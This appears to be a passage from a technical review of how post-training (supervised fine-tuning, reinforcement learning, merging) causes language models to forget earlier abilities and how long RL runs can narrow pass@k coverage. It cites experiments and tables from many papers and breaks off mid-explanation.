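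Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10% and moderate if it is between 10% and 20%. By that standard, most of the models had low to moderate forgetting, much less than researchers had expected from earlier experiments that trained models on one task after another. However, the percentages are larger as shares of what a model had learned before post-training. Llama 3.1 8B forgot 10.8% of all the answers, about a fifth of those it had learned.

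The biggest gains were in mathematics and logic. QwQ-32B and three models that DeepSeek trained on its R1 model's reasoning each went from wrong to right on about half of the mathematics problems that require a written solution. They forgot only about 1%, but they had few correct answers to lose. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, could solve fewer than 4% of these problems. Some of the gains in Qwen models may come from leaked questions, since this group of tests includes MATH-500, which Qwen2.5-Math could partly recite. But Llama gained a similar amount, which a leak in Qwen's data can't explain.

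Forgetting was generally worst in the categories that Harmon and colleagues call culture and knowledge. The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on R1's reasoning forgot 29% of the culture answers. But the category names are misleading. The culture category has only two sets of questions, one about sports and one about recommending films. The knowledge category includes general facts, but also object counting and questions about short stories. Models forgot less in a much broader category that covers history, law, geography and the social sciences. The Qwen2.5 assistants forgot between 5% and 9% of those answers. So the results don't establish that post-training is especially harmful to cultural knowledge.

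Many of the changes were also in how the models answered. The coding models sometimes gave a number when the test asked for the letter of an option, or put the answer inside a Python program. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct forgot 21.4% of the answers, mainly because it did not follow the requested format and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. When Harmon and colleagues used another language model to extract the answers from the responses, these extreme results shrank, but the overall pattern stayed the same. They also attribute much of the backward transfer to better instruction-following. Some answers may therefore count as forgotten or gained even though the knowledge stored in the model did not change.

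Larger models usually forgot less. Among models trained on a small set of reasoning examples called s1.1, forgetting fell from 7.7% with 7 billion parameters to 3.9% with 32 billion. Training on a small amount of data caused little forgetting. With large amounts of data, models trained only on code or mathematics tended to forget the most, and those trained on a mixture of subjects forgot less.

Harmon and colleagues combine SFT and reinforcement learning in their main analysis. When they separate the two in an appendix, they find no systematic difference, but this is weak evidence that both methods cause equal forgetting. They compared models that other teams had released, which differed in starting point, size and data as well as training method. Those differences could easily hide a real advantage for either method. The conclusion that mixed data protects a model has the same problem,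 because the teams that used mixed data may have done other things differently.

### When averaging fails

Harmon and colleagues also tested whether merging, which means averaging the weights of two models, could undo the forgetting. They merged three models with versions from before the training, and this did not reliably help. The worst result came from merging OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, with the assistant it came from. The merged model often repeated words or numbers without reaching an answer, and between 26% and 34% of all the questions were ones that the assistant had answered correctly but the merged model got wrong. A merge of Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model was worse than either of them in many subjects. The third merge, with an earlier OpenThinker model, was slightly better than both of the originals.

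Harmon and colleagues measured how far training had moved each model's parameters by dividing the size of the change by the size of the original parameters. The ratio was 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder, about 20% for OpenThinker3 and 1.8% for the earlier OpenThinker. Averaging assumes that the models between the two endpoints also work well, which is plausible when the endpoints are close together but much less so when they are far apart.

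This may explain why Lin and colleagues had better results. A short run of RLHF on a small model probably moved its parameters much less than months of extra pretraining on code would have. Harmon and colleagues also suggest that merging works better with eight or more models, but that can't explain the difference, because Lin and colleagues mostly averaged two. Three merges are too few to establish a safe limit on the ratio, but a developer could calculate the ratio in advance as a warning sign.

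### CapTrack and changes in behaviour

A model can keep all its knowledge and still become less useful. It might refuse reasonable requests, lose track of a conversation or stop following formatting instructions. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines forgetting more broadly, as any systematic change from the original model that worsens its abilities, default behaviour or reliability. In one of the paper's examples, further training on legal data raised Qwen 3 Next 80B's scores for knowledge and instruction-following by less than 1% but lowered its multilingual score by 16.4%.

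CapTrack combines 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 test items, into three groups. The table gives some of the largest declines after SFT on legal data.

| Group | What it measures | Example of a decline |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do with a good prompt, such as recall facts, reason and work in other languages | Llama's multilingual scores fell by up to 29.4% |
| WILL | What it does by default, such as whether it answers and at what length | Gemma's willingness to attempt requests with missing details fell by 54.9% |
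| HOW | How well it carries out instructions, such as using tools and keeping track of a conversation | Llama's scores for longer conversations fell by 16.6% |

These percentages are relative to the original model's score. A fall from 80 to 64 and a fall from 10 to 8 both count as 20%, so a large percentage drop may be only a few points.

Thede and colleagues trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families separately on legal and medical data, using either SFT or DPO. SFT caused much more forgetting. Under matched training conditions, average scores fell by 12.7% after SFT and by less than 3% after DPO. Using DPO after SFT reversed some of the damage. Llama's instruction-following was 13.5% below the original after SFT, but 1.7% below it after SFT followed by DPO.

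All seven models were already assistants when the experiment began, so the results are most relevant to companies that adapt a released model to their own field. They are less informative about the first round of post-training, when a base model has few assistant behaviors to lose.

Damage is harder to define in the WILL group than in a test of knowledge. SFT made Llama's and Gemma's answers more than a third shorter by CapTrack's measure of length. Some users would call that an improvement, and the models may just have copied the style of the new training examples. Refusing a request that lacks essential details can also be sensible. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes are trade-offs that depend on how the model is used. Their average across all the measures is therefore a poor guide to lost ability, and the separate scores are more useful.

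The separate scores are still averages, so gains and losses within a test can cancel out. Harmon and colleagues' method would detect those changes but would miss a shift in tone or in the handling of long conversations. Someone deciding whether to replace one version of a model with another would want both the separate scores and this method.

CapTrack also provides a more controlled test of whether broader training data prevents forgetting. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with the same amount of general data from the Tülu 3 project and kept everything else the same. Some abilities declined less and others more, with no consistent advantage. Half of the original SFT data was already general, so this was a milder contrast than comparing a model trained only on code with one trained on many subjects. But removing the general part of the legal data had similarly mixed effects.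 Broad data may protect against the worst losses but not reliably prevent forgetting.

Merging and LoRA reduced forgetting in these experiments, but they also reduced what the models learned about law. Merged models that kept more of the new parameters did better on legal tasks but forgot more elsewhere. This matches the trade-off Lin and colleagues found between reward and other abilities. A developer can choose how much forgetting to accept in exchange for new learning, but neither method removed the trade-off.

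CapTrack tests reinforcement learning only in a small additional experiment, in which Thede and colleagues trained the medium-sized models on legal data with GRPO. Average forgetting was about as low as with DPO, although some models lost more of their ability to carry out instructions reliably.

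## Why reinforcement learning usually forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when both start from the same model and train it on the same task. The leading explanation is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, which keeps it close to where it started. But experiments from late 2026 suggest that much of the gap came from running SFT with overly aggressive settings. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between the two methods, but the released models they compared differed in many other ways.

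### Head-to-head comparisons

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured how much accuracy fell on the other tasks, on MATH problems and on two safety tests. For SFT, the models imitated correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, while for reinforcement learning they were trained using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The table shows the results for the two largest models, in percentage points. A negative loss means accuracy improved.

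| Model and task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

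SFT learned more than GRPO on IFEval, which could explain some of its extra forgetting there. It can't explain the Countdown results, where GRPO learned more than twice as much as SFT and forgot nothing.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and when they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and other tasks, so their result doesn't depend on one bad choice of settings. Reinforcement learning left scores on other tasks almost unchanged. With SFT, those scores fell as the model got better at the new task, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. When SFT was used on the science questions, the trade-off was about the same for models with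 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Losses in released models

SFT can also cause large losses of general ability in the models that people download. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were made from. Sixteen were popular mathematics and coding models, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate nutrition from descriptions of meals. General abilities fell by 33.2 points on average.

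That average gives equal weight to 11 measures, and the two largest falls, of about 75 points each, come from the three nutrition models. Without those two measures, the average is 23.7 points. Many of the measures also depend more on format or language than on knowledge. After training only on English, the nutrition models replied in the user's language 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%. This could be a change in their default reply language rather than a loss of ability in other languages.

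Tang and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The original model then sees the question and that answer, and writes the final reply. It is told to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. On the 2024 AIME problems, the original models averaged 11.3%, the fine-tuned ones 56.0%, and the combination 53.8%. On IFEval, fine-tuning had lowered the same mathematics models' score from 71.3% to 52.7%, and the combination scored 69.8%. Across all the measures, the combination kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the losses. The method doesn't repair the fine-tuned model, and every question requires running two models.

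### Reweighting and imitation

A small example shows why learning from a model's own answers might change it less. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer, A, with probability 0.6, and two right answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning rewards B and C equally. In the ideal case, it removes A and scales up the right answers in proportion, so B gets 0.75 and C gets 0.25. The KL divergence of the new model from the base is

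$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.3}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.1}=\ln 2.5\approx 0.92\ \text{nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Now suppose that SFT teaches the model to imitate a teacher who always writes C. The divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30 nats. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved two and a half times as far. Even a teacher who always wrote B, the model's own favourite, would move it 1.20 nats. No mixture of B and C costs less than 0.92.

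Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct model with the smallest divergence from the starting point, a tendency they call RL's Razor. The proof assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that the model can represent the distributions involved, and that each round of training fits the reweighted answers almost exactly. Real neural networks don't fully satisfy these conditions. For example, if the model consisted of just three adjustable scores and training took very small steps, B would grow faster than C because the model writes it more often. By the time A had fallen to 1%, B would be at about 95% and C at 4%. The divergence would be 1.02 nats, still far below the divergence from imitating C.

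The example also depends on there being more than one right answer. If C were the only one, both methods would end at C, 2.30 nats from the base model. Language model tasks usually meet this condition because there are many ways to write a correct solution. The base model must also produce right answers some of the time, or reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

Finally, the proof covers only how far the model moves on the new task. It doesn't show that moving further makes the model forget other things. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, suggest a possible link using a simple mathematical model where several tokens express "yes" and several express "no". Suppose a teacher always uses the same word for "yes" but varies the wording of "no". A model that imitates the teacher may give "yes" a total probability of 45%, all on one word, and "no"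 55%, split evenly between two words. If it outputs the single most likely word, it answers "yes", even though "no" has the higher total probability. Liang and colleagues prove that picking up a teacher's style in this way can cause errors on an earlier task, even when every example is correct. Reinforcement learning avoids these errors because it rewards all correct wordings equally. But the proof assumes a linear model that starts with no preference among wordings, which isn't true of any real language model.

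### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the link on an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to recognize clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, where naming any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In their language-model experiments, it explained 71%.

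They also changed the divergence directly. For each image, they found the mixture of correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, then used SFT to train the network on that mixture. This version of SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. That is better evidence than the correlations because only the labels used in SFT changed.

The measure that best predicted forgetting reverses the direction of the one in the proof, so it averages over the base model's answers instead of the new model's. In the example with A, B and C, it would be infinite for both methods, because the base model often gives an answer that the new model never does. If training leaves 1% probability on each unwanted answer, the measure is 2.09 nats for reweighting and 3.25 for imitating C, so it is still lower for reweighting. In the digit experiment, the two directions predicted forgetting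 about equally well, explaining 96% and 93% of the variation.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. How much a model forgets at a given divergence seems to depend heavily on the task. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 14 points on other tasks after training on MMLU moved it only 3 nats from the original model, while Llama 3.2 1B lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown moved it 71 nats. Within each task, GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but of the two kinds of SFT, the one with less divergence didn't always forget less. KL divergence may therefore be useful for comparing training runs on the same task, but the number of nats alone doesn't predict how much a model will forget.

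### On-policy data, the KL penalty and the size of updates

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways that might protect the model from forgetting. One is the KL penalty, though this protection usually seems not to depend on it. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the balance between gains and losses stayed about the same in every case except Llama models trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their language-model and robot experiments, and reinforcement learning still forgot less than SFT.

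GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, whereas SFT only makes right ones more likely. To separate this from the source of the answers, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Learns only from right answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

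The source of the answers made the difference. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each answer's score with the average for its prompt. Models trained with REINFORCE forgot little, but they also learned less. On Countdown, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO. A model that learns less may forget less for that reason alone.

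The size of the parameter changes is another possible explanation. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changes the parameters far more than reinforcement learning does in every layer, and suggests that these larger updates overwrite earlier learning. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, however, the size of the changes explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure. Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes. The researchers also examined an earlier finding that reinforcement learning leaves most parameters untouched. In their models, this was a rounding effect, because the number format used for training was too coarse to record very small updates. When they used a more precise format, no parameters were left untouched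 and performance stayed the same.

That leaves on-policy data as the best-supported explanation, but one result doesn't fit the simple version of it. Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began. In the example with A, B and C, three-quarters of these answers would be B and one-quarter C, the mixture that requires the least change to the model. Yet this kind of SFT still caused a lot of forgetting. After training on MMLU this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks and had a divergence of 39 nats, compared with 0.3 points and 4 nats after GRPO.

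The model can drift a long way even when its training data starts close to its own behaviour. One likely reason is that the researchers collected at most five answers to each question and trained on them twice, which may have taught the model the exact wording of those answers. GRPO uses fresh answers for every update. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched its usual gains with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than full reinforcement learning because the model doesn't need to write new answers at every step.

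### SFT with gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy data is necessary. They reran several of the earlier experiments with a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, and a smaller batch size, which allows more updates in the same number of passes through the data. Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. With the new settings, ordinary SFT matched GRPO's score on MMLU and lost essentially nothing on other tasks.

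The result was similar for Qwen2.5 7B on tool use. With the gentler settings, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, about one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. A developer who looked only at the tool-use score would have picked the settings that did more damage.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate. They reported that it reduced forgetting, but that the model couldn't reach the same score on the new task, even with more training. They ran that test on SFT with the model's own answers, and they don't report adjusting the batch size along with the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings, but never a learning rate below 0.00001 for their language models, so they may also have missed SFT's best results.

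Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, help to explain why smaller steps do less damage. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at different learning rates, and compared the results once they fitted the training data equally well. The models trained with higher learning rates had lost more of their general ability, and their internal representations had changed more. Larger steps change the representations more for the same improvement in fit, because doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the change but less than doubles the improvement.

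The choice of teacher also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3 14B, which belongs to the teacher's family. On GPQA Diamond, the Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the difference in forgetting to how closely teacher and student match. But the Gemma model had already been trained as an assistant, while the Qwen model was a base model, so Gemma also had more learned behaviour to lose.

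On-policy training may still be the safer choice for a developer who can't test many settings. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method in which the model generates its own answer and a copy of the model, given the correct solution, guides it token by token. Self-distillation preserved earlier abilities over a wider range of settings than SFT did, although aggressive settings still caused forgetting. The team compared SFT with GRPO much less extensively, so it is less clear how far GRPO's settings can vary before the model forgets.

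### When reinforcement learning makes other tasks worse

Most of these comparisons use short questions with a single reply. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO to act over many steps in five simulated environments, including a shopping website, a search tool and a household. Training in one environment raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score there by 15 to 65 points, but raised its score in environments it hadn't trained in by an average of only 3.4 points.

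That small average includes some real losses. Across both model sizes, scores fell in 12 of the 40 combinations of a training environment and a different test environment. Most of the falls were small, but after training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the shopping site dropped from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list. On the shopping site, which has no such list, it often failed to choose a valid action. By contrast, an agent trained on the search tool gained 18.5 points on the shopping site, where knowing how to search is useful.

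The same study found little forgetting when the model trained in one environment and then another. A model trained on the shopping site scored 86.5 there, and 86.3 after further training in a crafting game. So reinforcement learning mostly preserved skills it had recently taught the model, but could damage weaker skills the model already had. Xi and colleagues didn't train matching SFT agents, so these losses don't show that SFT would have been better.

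Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect some forgetting from reinforcement learning. They simulated training with bell curves, one representing old knowledge and another the new task. When the model had a separate curve for each, reinforcement learning moved the second and left the first almost unchanged, while SFT reduced the overlap with old knowledge by 12%. When the model had only one curve for both, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT (70% against 64%). Even with two curves, reinforcement learning began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did. Bell curves are a crude approximation of a language model, but the results suggest that reinforcement learning is safest when the new task builds on behaviour the model already has.

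### The starting model

How much a model forgets also depends on its pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, saved at different points in its pretraining, to follow instructions. The versions trained for longer were better before fine-tuning, but afterwards the one trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

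Longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. In experiments on small models, adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters did more harm to models with more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also harmed these models more. Longer pretraining still improves the model before fine-tuning, but eventually the extra damage from fine-tuning exceeds that improvement.

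Springer and colleagues didn't see the problem in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so a 7-billion-parameter model might need far more text before the problem appeared. For each version, they also chose the learning rate that scored best on the new task, the practice that Joshi and colleagues found can lead to severe forgetting. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate can delay the damage, though the model then does somewhat worse on the new task.

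Rofin and colleagues argue that models become more sensitive to changes in their parameters mainly because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, rather than because of the amount of text. The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Its sensitivity stayed flat during that time and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

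The timing is persuasive, but Rofin and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove causation. The learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, and the models trained on more text were still more fragile. But longer runs spent more steps at low learning rates, so the effect of low learning rates is hard to separate from the effect of more text.

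If the falling learning rate is responsible, developers could avoid some of the damage by keeping the rate constant during pre-training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that this approach gives better results after SFT. Its experiments include billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

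All three studies used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning might damage a fragile model less if it changes the model less, but Springer and colleagues left that question to future work.

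## How long reinforcement learning runs can narrow what a model solves

Reinforcement learning usually does less harm than supervised fine-tuning to skills outside the training task, but a long run can narrow the range of problems a model can solve within that task. The model gets more problems right on the first try, but when given many tries, it can solve fewer problems than it could before the run. Researchers disagree about how common this narrowing is and whether it amounts to a loss of reasoning ability.

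### One try and many tries

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent try,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k scores on its problems. At large k, it measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all. In this invented two-problem example, training makes the model better at one problem and much worse at the other.

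| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Success rate on problem B | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| Average pass@3 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Average pass@64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Before training, the chance that all 64 tries at problem B fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so the model almost always solves it at least once. The trained model scores higher with one or two tries but lower with three or more. It is the better choice for someone who reads a single answer, but someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running tests on code, may do better with the untrained model.

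Testing can't confirm that a model's true success rate on a problem is exactly zero. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.04%. A "lost" problem is therefore one where correct answers have become too rare to find in the number of tries the researchers used.

### Base models at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR with up to 1,024 tries per problem. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six tests ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested programming and mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems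 with a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

To see how this develops, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and kept another 821 for testing.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
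|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the benefit and hardly any narrowing. Over the next 300, pass@1 on held-out problems rose by only 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4. The model also overfit the training problems during those 300 steps, and the generalization gap in pass@1 grew from 1 point to 14. By step 450, at 128 problems per step, it had gone through the training set about 29 times. But this overfitting can't fully explain the narrowing, because coverage fell on the training problems too.

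Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. This would also fit the gains that random rewards produced in Qwen models. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. A Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested, so learning from a stronger model can evidently widen the range of problems a model can solve.

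These curves are noisy at the largest k. The researchers drew only that many answers per problem, so each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, and one AIME problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. The steady fall across hundreds of Omni-MATH problems is better evidence than any single point where two curves cross.

### Longer training and broader tasks

Researchers at Nvidia reported a counterexample in 2025 with ProRL, a much longer run on a wider range of tasks. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced its reference model, so the penalty didn't permanently hold the model close to its starting point. ProRL argued that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped too soon for the model to discover anything new.

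Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several of ProRL's developers, tested that claim in *The Invisible Leash*. They gave each model up to 16,384 tries per problem, depending on the benchmark, and recorded which problems it had gained or lost. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Model after RLVR | Solved before | Lost | Unsolved before | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
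| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,563 | 175 (6.8%) | 841 | 48 (5.7%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,771 | 56 (2.0%) | 633 | 28 (4.4%) |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,771 | 86 (3.1%) | 633 | 26 (4.1%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,441 | 23 (0.9%) | 509 | 8 (1.6%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,497 | 23 (0.9%) | 453 | 16 (3.5%) |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, so coverage shrank. But the starting models had already solved most of the problems, leaving them far more problems to lose than to gain. Four of the five models gained a larger share of the unsolved problems than they lost of the solved ones. The larger models lost very little. Chance explains some of the changes, since a problem that a model solves once in 10,000 tries may appear solved in one test and unsolved in the next. But chance alone would make ProRL's gains and losses about equal.

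The totals also hide large differences between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the success rate with one try from 12% to 96%, and both models reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On three other types of puzzle, ProRL still had higher coverage at the largest number of tries. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one try and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 tries ProRL reached only 30% while the starting model reached 40%.

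Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with SFT and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At 256 tries per problem, the SFT model matched or beat the base model's coverage on all six mathematics tests, while the DAPO model fell below it on four. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow what a model solves on the trained task more than SFT does.

ProRL's developers later found that the model stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and got worse with more training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *BroRL* that the algorithm was sampling too few answers to each problem. If a particular correct solution has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer, a group of 16 answers will miss it 85% of the time, and a group of 512 only 0.6% of the time. When the group misses it and the sampled answers earn a positive reward overall, the update tends to lower the probability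 of everything outside the sample, including that solution.

When Liu and colleagues resumed training with 512 answers per problem instead of 16, the model's mathematics scores began to rise again. This experiment is better evidence than their theoretical argument, which treats an answer as a single token and covers only one update. But a higher average score doesn't show that the model could again solve the problems it had stopped solving. Yue and colleagues had tried 32 answers per problem instead of 8, in a shorter run, and found that coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

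The choice of task may matter more than the length of training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested Guru, a pair of models trained by reinforcement learning in several subjects. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter version and its base model showed the crossover that Yue and colleagues describe. On Zebra Puzzle, a set of artificial logic puzzles, both the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions could solve problems that their base models could not. Such puzzles are probably rare in pretraining text. Reinforcement learning may expand what a model can solve mainly where pretraining has left a lot to learn, which would also explain why 39 of ProRL's 48 gains were outside mathematics.

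### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Part of a base model's lead when k, the number of tries, is large could therefore be luck.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the model's answers are correct. In the example with problems A and B, the untrained model scores higher when τ is 3%, the two models tie at 20%, and the trained model scores higher at 60%. A high threshold filters out lucky guesses but also sound solutions that the model rarely finds, so it measures reliability and can't settle a dispute about coverage.

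In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, and counted an answer only if another language model judged the reasoning to be correct too. When only final answers were checked, the base model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts (k) grew, and sometimes overtook it. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. There was little difference on MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition, and no improvement on Minerva.

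Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the models' reasoning themselves. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they show no sign that guessing helped the base model more. A seventh AIME solution from the base model skipped so many steps that the researchers couldn't classify it. A stricter judge might reject many such solutions, which would exaggerate the trained model's lead in Wen and colleagues' results.

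Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base models' lead in mathematics. But Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming, where guessing can't explain it because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a guess.

### Why training drifts on a fixed dataset

During reinforcement learning, a model can lose the ability to solve problems that are still in its training set. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trace this to how reinforcement learning selects its own training data. GRPO gets no signal from a problem when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. For a group of eight, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is right.

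| Success rate on the problem | Chance that a group of eight gives a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

The forgetting then develops in four steps:

1. The model masters some problems, and they mostly stop affecting its training.
2. Other problems come within reach and begin to supply most of the signal. The dataset hasn't changed, but the part of it that shapes the model has. The answers that earn rewards change too, because the model writes them.
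3. Updates for the new problems lower the success rate on some of the old ones. If the rate on an old problem falls from 99% to 90%, wrong answers appear in its groups again and the model relearns it. Success on that problem can swing up and down in this way throughout training.
4. If the rate falls close to zero, the model no longer writes any correct answers to reward, and the problem stays lost.

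To test whether this drift causes forgetting by itself, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers that earned positive weights during GRPO runs. They then trained the starting model on those answers by SFT, once in the order the run had produced them and once in random order. The settings were the same both times, so only the order could make a difference.

They measured progress with two quantities. Let $m(q,t)$ be the model's success rate on problem $q$ at checkpoint $t$, and let $m^\star(q,t)$ be its best rate on that problem up to then. The averages below are over all problems:

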